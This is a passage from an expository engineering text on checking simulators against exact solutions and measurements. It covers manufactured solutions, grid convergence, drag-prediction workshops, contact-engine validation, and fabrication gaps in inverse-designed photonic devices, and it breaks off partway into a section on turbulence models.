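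Contact engines also differ greatly. Zhou and colleagues placed a can in a basket in 300 slightly different positions and let each engine remove the overlap between the two. PhysX, with the benchmark's settings, threw the can out in 91 per cent of them. MuJoCo, with its default settings, did so in 5 per cent, and limiting PhysX's separation speed to 0.1 metres per second reduced its figure to zero. But when they reran a task of placing various objects in a basket, this time keeping a speed limit in force throughout, the success rate fell from 87.5 to 50 per cent.

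## Tests of simulators against exact solutions and measurements

Engineers look for a simulator's errors, including those that aren't obvious, by comparing its output with an answer they trust, either from mathematics (verification) or from measurement (validation).

### Starting from the answer

Practical problems rarely have known exact solutions, so testers using the method of manufactured solutions choose a solution first and then work out which problem it solves.

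Take the heated rod again, with ice at the right-hand end but insulation at the left. If f is the heat input per unit length, the temperature u obeys −u″ = f, where u″ is the second derivative of u. The tester picks a temperature that suits both ends, such as

u = cos(πx/2),

which is level at the insulated end and zero at the ice. Differentiating it twice gives the heat input that would produce it:

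f = (π²/4) cos(πx/2).

The tester enters this heat input, runs the program and compares the computed temperatures with the cosine. A real heater doesn't have to be able to produce the heat input. *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* points out that benchmark solutions needn't be realistic, because verification is purely mathematical. But they must be complicated enough to reveal errors. A straight-line temperature between two fixed ends needs no heat input, so a program with the wrong conductivity would still reproduce it perfectly.

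A single run settles little, since even a correct program has some discretization error. What matters is how fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. The observed order of accuracy is

p = log₂(error with spacing h ÷ error with spacing h/2).

A standard method for the rod stores the temperature at evenly spaced points and has order 2, so halving the spacing should divide the error by four. Now suppose a programmer represents the insulation by giving the first two points the same temperature. That sounds reasonable, because no heat flows between equal temperatures, but the heat produced in the first half-interval goes missing. The errors at the insulated end are then:

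| Spacing | Correct program | Program with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.206% | 12.1% |
| 1/20 | 0.051% | 6.1% |
| 1/40 | 0.013% | 3.1% |
| Observed order | 2 | 1 |

Only the order of convergence reveals the mistake, because the faulty program still approaches the right temperature and a plot of its results on a fine grid would look convincing.

In *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Roy, Nelson and colleagues applied this test to two air-flow simulators and observed second-order accuracy in both, as expected from their numerical methods. Comparing two programs is easier, but it isn't rigorous according to the documentation of the flow program Nalu, because the second program has errors of its own. At the third High-Lift Prediction Workshop, where teams simulate aircraft with their flaps extended, only 30 per cent of the programs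 passed a verification exercise for a widely used turbulence model.

The method finds only mistakes that affect how fast the error declines, and only in the parts of the program that the chosen solution exercises. It is also harder to apply to contact, because motion with an impact isn't smooth and even a correct program may fall short of its nominal order of accuracy.

### Estimating the error without the answer

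A verified program can still give an inaccurate answer on a coarse grid. When nobody knows the exact solution, engineers estimate the remaining error by solving the same problem on several grids, a procedure called solution verification.

Suppose a wing's computed drag coefficient is 0.0280 on a coarse grid, 0.0262 on one with half the spacing and 0.0256 on one with half the spacing again. Assume that the error is proportional to h to the power p. Each halving then divides the error by 2^p, and it divides the change from one grid to the next by the same factor. The two changes are 0.0018 and 0.0006, so

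2^p = 0.0018/0.0006 = 3, and p = log₂ 3 = 1.58.

Further halvings would lower the drag by 0.0002, then by a third of that, and so on. These changes add up to 0.0006/(3 − 1) = 0.0003. This method, called Richardson extrapolation, gives an estimate of 0.0253 for an infinitely fine grid.

The grid convergence index, which Patrick Roache proposed in 1994, turns the estimated error into a cautious percentage. It divides the error by the fine-grid value and multiplies the result by a safety factor, normally 1.25 when three grids are available:

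1.25 × 0.0003/0.0256 = 1.5 per cent.

The safety factor comes from experience, and the calculation depends on the assumed pattern of errors. If the third value had been 0.0264 instead of 0.0256, the drag would have gone down and then up, and the formula would give no order. An observed order of 1.58 from a second-order method is also a mild warning, since it may mean the grids are still too coarse or a shock wave is reducing the accuracy.

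The index is therefore weaker than the two-sided bounds available for heat flow, and an optimizer can find designs for which it fails. In the earlier example of a point hinge, halving the element size removes only about 5 per cent of the error in compliance. An engineer who used two grids and assumed the usual order of 2 would see little change between them and estimate the remaining error at about a fiftieth of its true size. With a third grid, the engineer would find an order of about 0.08, which is too low to trust the extrapolation.

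### Comparing a prediction with a measurement

Rumsey and Thomas, of NASA, tested two flow programs on a manufactured solution and then on a case from a real experiment. Both programs agreed with the exact manufactured solution and with each other. Rumsey and Thomas expected less agreement with the experiment, because errors in the turbulence model and in the measurements may prevent a close match however fine the grid is.

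The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard, V&V 20, for separating these causes as far as possible. Let E be the simulated value minus the measured one. The engineer estimates the uncertainty from the numerical solution, from the simulator's inputs and from the measurement, then combines them as

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

The error due to the model itself probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val.

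Aerodynamicists count drag in units of 0.0001, so the fine-grid result above is 256 counts. Its convergence index gives a numerical uncertainty of about 4 counts. If the inputs contribute 3 counts of uncertainty and the wind tunnel 2, u_val is about 5.4. A tunnel measurement of 248 counts would then make E equal to 8, and the model would overpredict drag by between 3 and 13 counts. If the tunnel's uncertainty were 10 counts instead of 2, u_val would be 11 and the same discrepancy could be due to chance. Agreement within the uncertainty may therefore reflect a poor experiment rather than a good simulator. The standard does not set an acceptable level of model error, because that depends on how the engineer will use the prediction.

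### Two decades of drag predictions

Aircraft designers have the longest public record of such comparisons. Since 2001, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has held Drag Prediction Workshops, where teams from industry, universities and government simulate the same aircraft shape. Most teams solve the equations of air flow with a turbulence model, which approximates the average effect of eddies too small to simulate.

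Tinoco, Brodersen and colleagues report in *Summary of Data from the Sixth AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop* that predictions for a single flight condition at the first workshop were spread over 270 drag counts, roughly the entire drag of the airliner shape used in later workshops. By 2009 the spread was 41 counts, excluding one outlier. In 2016, when the organizers supplied shared grids and the measured bend of the wing, most results were within 5 to 10 counts of one another.

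Wind tunnel measurements also have errors, because the tunnel walls and the rod that holds the model disturb the flow, and the corrections for this are approximate. Tinoco and colleagues consider an absolute measurement of drag in free air "impractical if not impossible", but they have more confidence in differences in drag between two similar shapes. Adding engine housings and their supports to the 2016 model raised the measured drag by 22.8 counts, give or take 1.2, and most simulations predicted an increase within that range.

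That is encouraging for design by optimization, because regret depends on how the simulator's error differs between designs. Part of the error in these programs is shared. *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model*, by Tinoco and Keye, summarizes the seventh workshop, in 2022, to which 18 teams sent 33 sets of results. The simulations put too much lift near the rear edge of the outer wing, and the excess changed little with the angle of the wing. When Tinoco and Keye shifted every result to pass through one measured point, the curves were essentially identical up to a lift coefficient of about 0.57. Agreement between programs is poor evidence of accuracy when they share a bias like this.

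The agreement ends when the air stops following the wing's surface (separation). At an angle of 4.25 degrees, the 2022 results differed by 0.05 in lift coefficient and by 0.043 in the coefficient for pitching moment, the tendency of the nose to rise or drop. An error in pitching moment can affect safety. A few solutions matched the measurements very well at high angles, but Tinoco and Keye do not settle why. The 2016 results had a similar spread. Even after Tinoco and colleagues removed the outliers, the remaining 21 solutions differed by 0.063 in lift coefficient at 4 degrees.

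*Summary of DLR Results from the Seventh AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop* (Keye, Brodersen and Melber-Wilkending, 2024) reports results from three turbulence models run in the same program at DLR, Germany's aerospace research centre. With the flow mostly attached, the extrapolated drag was 269.9, 271.4 or 274.6 counts depending on the model, and going from the coarsest grid to the finest changed it by only about 3.5 counts. But between 3.75 and 4 degrees angle of attack, the simplest model produced a sudden patch of separated flow where the wing joins the body, and the lift dropped. Neither appeared in the wind tunnel. Keye and colleagues call the patch a purely numerical effect and trace it to stresses that this turbulence model leaves out, so it would usually be classed as a model-form error. A finer grid wouldn't be expected to fix such an error. In their milder test case, the separated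 patch almost vanished on the coarsest grid and grew as the grid became finer.

A simulation can also match one measured number because its errors cancel. At the High-Lift workshop, some simulations predicted the maximum lift very well, but they typically had too much flow separation on the outer wing and too little on the inner wing. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel for a different wing.

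AIAA scheduled the eighth Drag Prediction Workshop for June 2026, jointly with a workshop on flexible aircraft. According to slides from AIAA's *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base* (2024), the workshop's papers were planned for January 2027. One working group has been trying to find out why the 2022 results scattered. By the *DPW-8 & AePW-4 All-Hands Meeting and Mini Workshop 1* (2025), that group had returned from the whole aircraft to a two-dimensional wing section, and a second group was studying how much of the disagreement with experiment comes from the wind tunnel.

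Twenty years of shared test cases have brought most programs' results for attached flow within a few per cent of one another. Their results differ widely for the same wing at an angle of attack a degree or two higher. The equations of air flow are nonlinear, so the agreement in attached flow doesn't fit neatly with the idea that linear physics is what makes a simulator trustworthy.

### How well a solver predicts a bending wing

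The workshops also include a test involving small-strain elasticity. A wing bends and twists in the tunnel, and cameras can track markers on its surface. Some teams predicted this deformation by coupling a flow program to a structural one, instead of using the measured shape.

In 2016 four teams calculated how the aircraft's wing would bend in the tunnel. Their results agreed well with the measurements, but the structural model they were given didn't specify where the aircraft was held. Two teams assumed that the wing was fixed rigidly at its root. The tunnel actually held the aircraft at a point inside the body, and the parts between that point and the root could also flex, so those two teams calculated too little bending. Refining the mesh couldn't have corrected this, because the solver was accurately solving a problem with the wrong support. The effect can be large for a simple part too.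 If a bracket one metre long sags by 10 millimetres when its wall mounting is perfectly rigid, it sags by another 1.7 millimetres if the mounting turns by a tenth of a degree.

Two teams repeated the exercise in 2022. For the main test condition, Tinoco and Keye mark wing-tip differences of at most 3 millimetres in bending and less than 0.1 degrees in twist. They caution that two solutions are too few for firm conclusions. The test also combines errors from the structural program with errors from the air-flow simulation, so it isolates structural errors less well than loading a bracket with weights. Still, the result fits the argument that errors in linear elasticity come mostly from inputs and supports.

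The classic check for an electromagnetic simulator is the scattering of light by a sphere, for which Gustav Mie published an exact solution in 1908. A program that reproduces this solution solves Maxwell's equations correctly for a smooth, simple shape. Matching it doesn't show that an engineer has entered the right permittivity for a real piece of silicon.

### Tossed cubes and landing robots

Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, carried out a comparable test of contact simulators. They took recordings of 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table and simulated each toss from its measured starting state in Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet. For each engine, they first searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the recordings. The average errors over a toss were:

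| Engine | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error (degrees) | Fitted friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5 | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7 | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5 | 0.36 |

Acosta and colleagues call this accurate, and it is impressive for an object that slides and tumbles. But these are best-case figures, because the fit used the same tosses as the test. Smaller time steps didn't improve the results, which suggests that most of the error comes from the contact models rather than the integration.

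The fitted friction coefficients are more worrying. Bullet matched the tosses best at 0.36, twice the value measured in a tilt test. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine may need its own value to make up for effects its contact model leaves out. Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term is meant to prevent fitted parameters from compensating for model errors in this way, which matters when someone uses the engine for a different task. A block sliding at 1 metre per second stops after 28 centimetres with a friction coefficient of 0.18, 14 centimetres with 0.36 and 51 centimetres with 0.10. An optimizer choosing how hard to push the cube across the table would get very different answers from Bullet and Drake, though the two predicted tosses almost equally well.

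The rotation errors also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. The engines did not reproduce the cube's slight bounce, which made little difference in most tosses. Occasionally, though, the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two settled on different faces. All three engines did poorly on some of the same tosses, often ones in which an edge or corner struck the table while sliding.

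For the second test, Acosta and colleagues used 22 landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They fed the measured motor torques into Drake and MuJoCo and compared 50 milliseconds of motion around the first impact. Both engines reproduced the vertical motion of the robot's pelvis well, including how quickly the landing slowed it. The fits were worst when Cassie landed on the rear of its feet. In those landings, the simulated robot twisted too much, possibly because a real foot touches the floor over an area and can resist twisting, while the simulated contacts were single points.

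Acosta and colleagues conclude that such engines can be suitable for designing and checking controllers, even for motions with hard impacts. However, their evidence covers only a 50-millisecond window, which they chose so that errors in the robot's spring and damping values would have little effect. Ten seconds of walking is 200 times as long. The test also replayed fixed torques, with no controller to correct the drift.

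Even a perfect contact model with fixed parameters couldn't predict every outcome. In *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, Bauza and Rodriguez (2017) recorded repeated pushes of an object across a surface. The outcomes varied enough that they modelled both the average and the spread, which depends on the push. Friction is one likely source of the variation. If it varied by 10 per cent between trials, the stopping distance of the sliding block above would vary by nearly 3 centimetres, which is twice Drake's average position error for the cube. In the ASME calculation, such variation adds to u_val and makes it harder to detect an error in the engine.

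### Designs that nobody has measured

A program that solves its equations with the right order of accuracy should do so for other smooth problems, but the size of the error still depends on the design, so the engineer has to repeat the grid study for each new one. Validation is harder to extend to new designs because the measurements cover a narrow range of cases. The Drag Prediction Workshops have used one family of airliner shapes since 2009, and the tosses involved one cube and one table.

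An optimizer moves away from the tested cases, and it may move towards the ones the simulator handles worst. If the cube's simulated rotation were wrong by 11 degrees in 93 per cent of tosses, and in the other 7 per cent the cube settled on a neighbouring face, 90 degrees off, the average error would be 16.5 degrees and the standard deviation 20, much like the real results for Drake and Bullet. An optimizer looking for the gentlest toss that turns the cube onto a chosen face will favour tosses in which the simulated cube only just tips over, and small errors at an edge decide the outcome of those tosses. If the real cube failed to tip in half of them, the average error would be about 50 degrees, even though the simulator had not changed.

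A search for lower drag can similarly lead to wings on which the flow is close to separating, where turbulence models disagree. Wind-tunnel tests of the optimized shapes are therefore stronger evidence than any number of tests on the starting shape. An engineer can add each new measurement to the validation data and run the search again, but the next optimum may also lie outside the tested range and would then need to be measured too.

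## Photonic devices designed by optimization, then made and measured

Photonic chips guide light along waveguides, narrow strips of silicon or silicon nitride surrounded by glass. A demultiplexer, a common component, receives several wavelengths through one waveguide and sends each to its own output. Designers usually start from a known layout and tune two to six dimensions, according to *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact and broadband on-chip wavelength demultiplexer* (Piggott, Lu and colleagues, 2015). In inverse design, they specify only how much light of each wavelength should reach each output, and an optimizer computes where to put the material.

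Engineers state transmission in decibels (dB). A loss of L decibels leaves a fraction 10^(−L/10) of the light, so 1 dB leaves 79 per cent and 3 dB leaves half. Crosstalk is light that reaches the wrong output, and a crosstalk of −20 dB means 1 per cent.

### From grey material to a finished layout

In *Integrated silicon nitride devices via inverse design*, Pita Ruiz, Dalvand and Ménard (2025) built a demultiplexer for wavelengths of 1,530, 1,550, 1,570 and 1,590 nanometres. Their optimizer began with a square 24 micrometres wide, filled with a hypothetical grey material whose refractive index was halfway between those of silicon nitride and glass. A full-wave simulation, which solves Maxwell's equations without simplifying them, computed the field throughout the square for light entering at the input. An adjoint simulation then modelled light travelling backwards from the outputs.

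Permittivity is the design variable here, as thickness was for the bracket. It appears in Maxwell's equation only in the term −ω²εE, so raising it slightly at one point changes the score in proportion to ω²λE, where E and λ are the fields at that point in the two simulations. The optimizer used this gradient to shift the material at every point slightly toward nitride or glass, then simulated the device again.

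No factory can make grey material, so the second stage forced each point towards one material or the other (binarization). A density filter, like the one used against checkerboards, first removed tiny holes and sharp corners. A steep function then pushed the filtered values towards the two extremes. With a common choice of function, a point that is 60 per cent nitride becomes 63 per cent at a steepness of 2 and 98 per cent at 20. Each increase in steepness can worsen the score, and the optimizer then needs extra iterations to recover.

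The third stage added explicit limits on the smallest solid part and the smallest gap. Pita Ruiz and colleagues set these limits at 160 nanometres, although their process could make features as small as 120 nanometres. All three stages used full simulations and adjoint gradients, and each iteration took between 50 minutes and about five hours on one computer.

The 2015 device separates 1,300-nanometre light from 1,550-nanometre light in a square 2.8 micrometres wide. To get a starting guess for the design, Piggott, Lu and colleagues required the fields to deliver the light correctly but let them violate Maxwell's equations, then reduced the violation as far as possible. The later stages used fields that obeyed the equations, so the final score didn't depend on physically impossible fields.

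### What the finished devices did

Pita Ruiz and colleagues measured three copies of their demultiplexer. They then made a second batch, of two devices, after a machine-learning model had adjusted the layout to compensate for expected manufacturing errors. The average results were:

| Intended wavelength (nm) | Simulated transmission | Measured peak, original layout | Measured peak, adjusted layout |
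|---|---|---|---|
| 1,530 | 81% | 68% at 1,511 nm | 76% at 1,517 nm |
| 1,550 | 85% | 74% at 1,531 nm | 76% at 1,537 nm |
| 1,570 | 89% | 79% at 1,551 nm | 71% at 1,557 nm |
| 1,590 | 85% | 79% at 1,571 nm | 83% at 1,577 nm |

Simulated values of −0.5 to −0.9 decibels became −1.0 to −1.7 in the first batch. The wavelengths transferred less well than these values. Every channel moved down by about 19 nanometres, almost the full 20-nanometre spacing between channels. Light at 1,550 nanometres, which should leave through the second output, is therefore within 2 nanometres of the third output's peak. The first three intended wavelengths would mostly come out of the wrong outputs, and the fourth would lie far beyond the last peak. With the adjusted layout, light at 1,550 nanometres falls between two peaks, 13 nanometres from the correct one and 7 from the wrong one.

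Whether this design transferred depends on how the device will be used. The real device separates four wavelengths nearly as efficiently as the simulated one, but a network whose lasers are fixed at the intended wavelengths couldn't use it as built. If the wavelength shift repeats from batch to batch, the designer can easily correct it by aiming 13 nanometres higher next time.

The 2015 device also lost more light than intended. It was specified to send more than 90 per cent of the light to the right output, but the measured loss of 2 to 4 dB meant that only 40 to 63 per cent arrived. (*Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* lists a smaller loss for it, 1.8 to 2.4 dB.) Three copies of the device behaved almost identically. In *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact on-chip narrowband three-channel wavelength demultiplexer*, Su, Piggott and colleagues (2017) reported a peak transmission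 of 59 per cent, compared with 70 in simulation, and crosstalk as high as 8.5 per cent, compared with 3.2.

University laboratories made these silicon devices, typically by drawing the pattern with an electron beam. Commercial foundries project the pattern through a mask, which is faster but less sharp. Piggott, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse-designed photonics for semiconductor foundries*, had four kinds of device made this way and measured one of each on three separate chips, or dies. The results varied by about ±0.6 dB, or roughly 15 per cent of the transmitted light, which was about the same as the measurement uncertainty. Despite this consistency, one device, a coupler that divides light equally between two outputs, worked around 1,505 nanometres instead of the central wavelength of 1,545 nanometres it was designed for. Its best operating range was only 45 nanometres wide, so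 the shift moved that range almost entirely out of the intended band.

The largest sample is in *Inverse-designed CWDM demultiplexer operated in O-band*, for which Cheung, Gadepalli and colleagues at Google and its sister company X measured a four-channel silicon device on 34 chips from a commercial foundry. The average wavelength shift was 4.2 nanometres, about a fifth of the channel spacing, with a standard deviation of only 0.67 nanometres. Worst-case loss averaged 2 to 3.3 dB depending on the channel, which leaves 63 to 47 per cent of the light, and worst-case crosstalk averaged 0.25 to 1.3 per cent. Watson (2024) wrote in a company post, *Toward AI-Enabled Silicon Photonics Design*, that the design platform can produce results in simulation and "replicate them in the real world". This is mostly fair, but the third channel differed noticeably from its simulation.

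Some published devices matched their predictions less closely. In *Inverse-Designed Silicon Nitride Nanophotonics* (2025), a two-band demultiplexer had a predicted worst crosstalk of about −8 dB (16 per cent). The measured crosstalk was about −7 dB in one band and −3 dB (50 per cent) in the other, where the device barely worked as a demultiplexer.

### Separating solver error from geometry error

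Researchers in this field usually blame such gaps on fabrication. One kind of evidence on whether they're right comes from comparing solvers. *invrs-gym* (2024), a collection of photonic design problems, reports that two different methods of solving Maxwell's equations gave closely matching efficiencies for the same light-deflecting grating. In *Quantized Inverse Design for Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2024), a new solver's fields differed by 2.1 per cent from those of an established program. That test was mild compared with simulating a device in which light is reflected many times, because it used a random, unoptimized object with a refractive index of 1.5, much lower than silicon's 3.5.

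Solver error can also be larger during optimization than in the final check. Piggott, Ma and colleagues optimized their foundry devices on a grid with 40-nanometre spacing, or about 11 grid steps per wavelength for 1,550-nanometre light in silicon. For a simple one-dimensional wave, a basic solver with that spacing misplaces a resonance by about 1.3 per cent, or 20 nanometres. They therefore simulated the finished designs again in a second, commercial program. Without such a check, an engineer could easily mistake solver error for a fabrication error.

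The third channel of the Google device departed from the simulation in the same way on all 34 chips, so random variation can't be the reason. The cause could be a faulty simulation or an etching error that recurs on every chip. To tell these apart, an engineer can image the finished device with an electron microscope, trace its real outline and simulate that shape. If the new simulation matches the measurement, the original solver was accurate and the shape was wrong.

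Pita Ruiz and colleagues attribute the discrepancies in the silicon nitride demultiplexer mainly to over-etching, which removes too much nitride. The direction of the shift is consistent with this, because removing nitride lowers the average permittivity and so moves the device's response to shorter wavelengths. The resonator in the earlier example shifted the other way. A shift of 19 nanometres is 1.2 per cent of the wavelength and corresponds to a drop of about 2.4 per cent in average permittivity.

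The second batch also supports the explanation, because crosstalk improved in every channel once the layout allowed for manufacturing errors. But the adjustment removed less than a third of the shift. The rest may also come from over-etching that the model underestimated, as Pita Ruiz and colleagues believe. However, a nitride film with a refractive index a few hundredths below the assumed 1.997 would produce a similar shift, and so would some solver errors.

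### Why small errors in shape matter so much

An optimized device works by interference. Light reaches each output along many paths, and the waves must arrive in step at the right output and cancel at the wrong ones. The silicon nitride device is about 31 times as long as the wavelength of light in the nitride. Suppose light crosses such a device along two equal paths, and an etching error makes the waves on one path travel 1 per cent too fast. The two sets of waves arrive about 111 degrees out of step, and the output power falls to 32 per cent of its intended value.

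Cancellation of unwanted light is even more sensitive to differences between the simulated device and the manufactured one. Pita Ruiz and colleagues also built a device that separates two polarizations of light. Its transmission fell from 93 per cent in simulation to between 81 and 83 per cent in measurement, while one of its unwanted signals rose about elevenfold, from 0.26 to 3 per cent.

The gradient formula implies that a device is most sensitive to changes where the forward and adjoint fields are both strong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics*, tested for this kind of uneven sensitivity in a two-channel demultiplexer. They trained a neural network on 2,200 simulated designs and used it to map the sensitive regions. They then filled in equal areas of about 0.03 square micrometres in three sensitive regions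 and one insensitive one, and built all the versions.

At 1,550 nanometres, filling the worst region reduced the original device's transmission by 57 per cent, while the same change in the insensitive region reduced it by 7 per cent. The simulations had predicted reductions of 29 and 3 per cent, so they identified the worst region correctly but underestimated both losses. They were less reliable for the other regions. One edit predicted to reduce transmission by 8 per cent reduced it by 42, and another reduced it slightly less than the edit in the supposedly insensitive region did. At 1,310 nanometres, the unedited device transmitted only 51 per cent of the light, compared with 92 per cent in the simulation. Park and colleagues suggest rough edges, uneven etching and stray reflections as causes of the larger losses.

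Etching errors also depend on the shape being etched. Mai, Sarode and colleagues (2026), in *Versatile Sleeve-and-Bulk Fabrication of Inversely Designed Nanophotonic Structures*, measured how much plasma etching enlarges holes in gallium arsenide. On their fitted line, the radius of a hole drawn at 100 nanometres grows by less than 1 nanometre, but the radius of a hole drawn at 50 nanometres grows by about 7.5, which makes its area 32 per cent too large. Shrinking every hole by the same amount can't correct both. Mai and colleagues used a size-dependent correction for small holes and etched larger features in two steps. For each of three designs, more than 90 per cent of the finished pattern overlapped the intended one.

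However, overlap is an incomplete measure of quality. *End-to-End Physical Design Automation Flow for Yield-Optimized Inverse-Designed Large-Scale Electronic-Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2026) points out that small errors in sensitive regions can dominate performance even when the total pattern error is small.

The optimizer makes this worse. If it evaluates only the perfect shape, a design whose performance collapses after a 5-nanometre error can score as well as one that would barely change. It may even select the fragile design, as in the earlier example of narrow resonances.

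### Designing for the factory

The simplest remedy is to forbid shapes that the foundry can't make. Foundries publish design rules on minimum widths, gaps, curvature and enclosed areas. Piggott, Ma and colleagues limited the curvature and gaps during optimization but still had to waive some of the foundry's rules for three of their four devices. The Google device needed no waivers because its optimizer adjusted the inputs of a program that can only draw layouts that obey the rules. *Inverse design of photonic devices with strict foundry fabrication constraints* (2022) describes the method. A small change in the inputs often leaves the drawing unchanged, so the program's true gradient is useless. The optimizer instead calculates the gradient of the score with respect to the drawing and applies it directly to the inputs, skipping the drawing program.

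A legal layout can still be sensitive to errors, so the 2015 and foundry projects optimized most devices over a broad range of wavelengths. A uniform error in size acts much like a change in wavelength, and a device that works across a 100-nanometre range can tolerate a 20-nanometre shift. A demultiplexer with channels 20 nanometres apart can't tolerate that much, because each channel has to end where the next begins.

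Designers can also optimize three versions of each candidate together, with its edges as drawn, moved outwards and moved inwards. This triples the number of simulations but favors designs that work in all three cases. *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* notes that the method assumes the three versions have the same topology. During manufacturing, a small hole may close completely, and the device may resemble none of the three versions. Another weakness is that real edges don't all move by the same distance, as Mai and colleagues' measurements show.

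The number of simulations grows quickly as more sources of error are included. Testing every combination of three values for each of five sources takes 243 simulations per candidate design. *Toward Intelligent Electronic-Photonic Design Automation for Large-Scale Photonic Integrated Circuits* (Zhou, Ma and Gu, 2025) describes a program that varies one source at a time and adds an estimated worst case, so the number of simulations grows only in proportion to the number of sources.

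An energy constraint requires the optimizer to keep most of the light inside the silicon. Less light then reaches the edges, where the errors are, and the optimizer is less likely to create small features.

The most direct remedy is to simulate fabrication as well as the light. A lithography model predicts the shape a layout will produce, and the optimizer scores that shape instead of the drawing. Zhou, Ma and Gu's program includes models of both lithography and etching. The adjustment to the silicon nitride demultiplexer was a simpler version, applied after optimization. These models have errors too, and an optimizer that uses one can favour layouts whose printed shape the model predicts wrongly. Foundries also don't always share the details needed to build an accurate model.

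Zhao, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design*, avoided the problem by optimizing on the physical chip. They projected patterns of light onto a slab of lithium niobate to change its refractive index at about 10,000 points. In each iteration they measured the chip's output and used a digital model only to estimate the gradient. An error in the model could send the search in a poor direction, but it couldn't raise the score, because the score came from the measurement.

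Each design took 10 to 20 minutes, after 43 hours of collecting data to fit the model. A device that rearranged four beams had crosstalk of at most 0.2 per cent, and one that rearranged eight had at most 5 per cent. The camera recorded only the light's intensity, so Zhao and colleagues assumed a flat phase across each output beam, and their estimates of lost light are lower limits.

### Scores that no device could reach

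Photonic devices also have physical limits that can expose a false score, and some of these need only a few lines of algebra. Suppose an optimizer claims to have found a passive device that sends light of one wavelength from either of two inputs into the same single-mode output. Let s₁ and s₂ be the amplitudes that reach the output when one unit of power enters through the first or the second input. Because the device is linear, an engineer can feed both inputs at once, with amplitudes proportional to s₁ and s₂ and phases chosen so that the two waves arrive in step. If the total input power is 1, the output power is

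|s₁|² + |s₂|².

A passive device can't produce energy, so this sum can't exceed 1. If both inputs transmit equally well, neither can deliver more than 50 per cent, so a simulated result of 70 per cent for both must be wrong.

Calculating the limit for a particular size and material usually requires a computer. *Heuristic Methods and Performance Bounds for Photonic Design* (2020) covers both these bounds and the methods that search for designs. One approach replaces Maxwell's equations, which have to hold at every point, with a smaller set of conditions that follow from them, such as energy balance in each region. Every real device meets these weaker conditions, so no real device can beat the best score they allow. If the computed limit for a certain footprint is 92 per cent, a simulated score of 95 means there is an error somewhere, while a score of 91 means a longer search could gain at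 most one percentage point.

This check can show that a simulated result is wrong, but not that it is right. A simulated transmission of 89 per cent at 1,570 nanometres violates no such general limit, yet the silicon nitride device didn't achieve it. *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* adds that computed bounds need to become stricter before designers can reliably use them to determine how large a device has to be.

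### Devices that nobody reports

All of these devices worked well enough to publish, but other attempts may have failed and gone unpublished. Piggott, Ma and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt to make inverse-designed devices in a foundry, and its measurements agreed poorly with simulation because the manufactured shapes differed from the design. Zhao and colleagues write that inverse-designed devices generally perform worse than their simulations predict, but nobody has published how many designs were sent for manufacture and how many of those worked.

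Many designs also never reach a factory. For example, Seo, Um and colleagues tested the method in *Physics-guided and fabrication-aware inverse design of photonic devices using diffusion models* (2025) on a waveguide bend and a colour filter for cameras, entirely in simulation. The published measurements therefore show that optimized photonic devices can transfer, but not how often they do. A foundry that makes chips for many customers could estimate that rate better by recording the predicted and measured performance of every inverse-designed device on its wafers, including those customers abandoned.

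## Aerodynamic shapes optimized against turbulence models

Aircraft designers use simulators that combine nonlinear but well-established flow equations with an approximate turbulence model fitted to data. These simulators therefore fall somewhere between the field solvers used for photonic chips and the contact engines used for robots.

### The stresses that averaging leaves unknown

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws to every small parcel of air. Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, and *Machine learning based uncertainty quantification of turbulence model for airfoils* (2022) defines three ways to handle them. Direct numerical simulation computes every eddy. Large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the large ones and uses a model for the rest. Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS), which takes the least computation, computes only the average flow and uses a model for the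 effect of all the eddies. According to *Evaluation of physics constrained data-driven methods for turbulence model uncertainty quantification* (2022), RANS is still the main tool for designing turbomachinery in industry, and the other two methods are unlikely to replace it in optimization soon.

Averaging creates a new unknown. Suppose that just above a wing the air's forward speed alternates between 9 and 11 metres per second, while its vertical speed alternates between 1 upwards and 1 downwards. The averages are 10 and 0. But if the slow air is always the air moving up, the average product of the two speeds is

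½ [9 × 1 + 11 × (−1)] = −1,

and not 10 × 0. The eddies carry forward momentum down to the wing even though, on average, no air moves down. This transfer acts like an extra friction force, called a Reynolds stress. There are six such stresses at every point, and the averaged equations don't determine them.

The usual way out is the Boussinesq assumption, which Zhang, Dwight and colleagues (2020), in *Customized data-driven RANS closures for bi-fidelity LES-RANS optimization*, use in their baseline model. It treats the eddies as if they made the air more viscous. For air flowing along a wall with average speed U at height y, it sets

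−(average of u′v′) = ν_t dU/dy,

where u′ and v′ are the departures from the average speeds and ν_t is the eddy viscosity. A turbulence model then has to supply ν_t at every point.

### A model built around flow along a wall

The Spalart–Allmaras model, which is common in aircraft design, calculates the eddy viscosity from a single equation. Shear creates eddy viscosity, a nearby wall destroys it, and it spreads into neighbouring air. In steady flow along a wall, outside the very thin layer that touches the surface, these effects balance:

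c₁ ν_t dU/dy + (1/σ) [d/dy(ν_t dν_t/dy) + c₃ (dν_t/dy)²] = c₂ (ν_t/y)².

The constants c₁ = 0.1355, c₃ = 0.622 and σ = 2/3 come mainly from fitting simple flows such as wakes. The remaining constant, c₂, comes from a well-known measurement. Near a smooth wall, dU/dy equals q/(κy), where κ is about 0.41 and q² is the friction on the wall divided by the air's density. The Reynolds stress there also equals q², so ν_t must be κqy. Putting this into the equation gives

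c₂ = c₁/κ² + (1 + c₃)/σ = 3.24,

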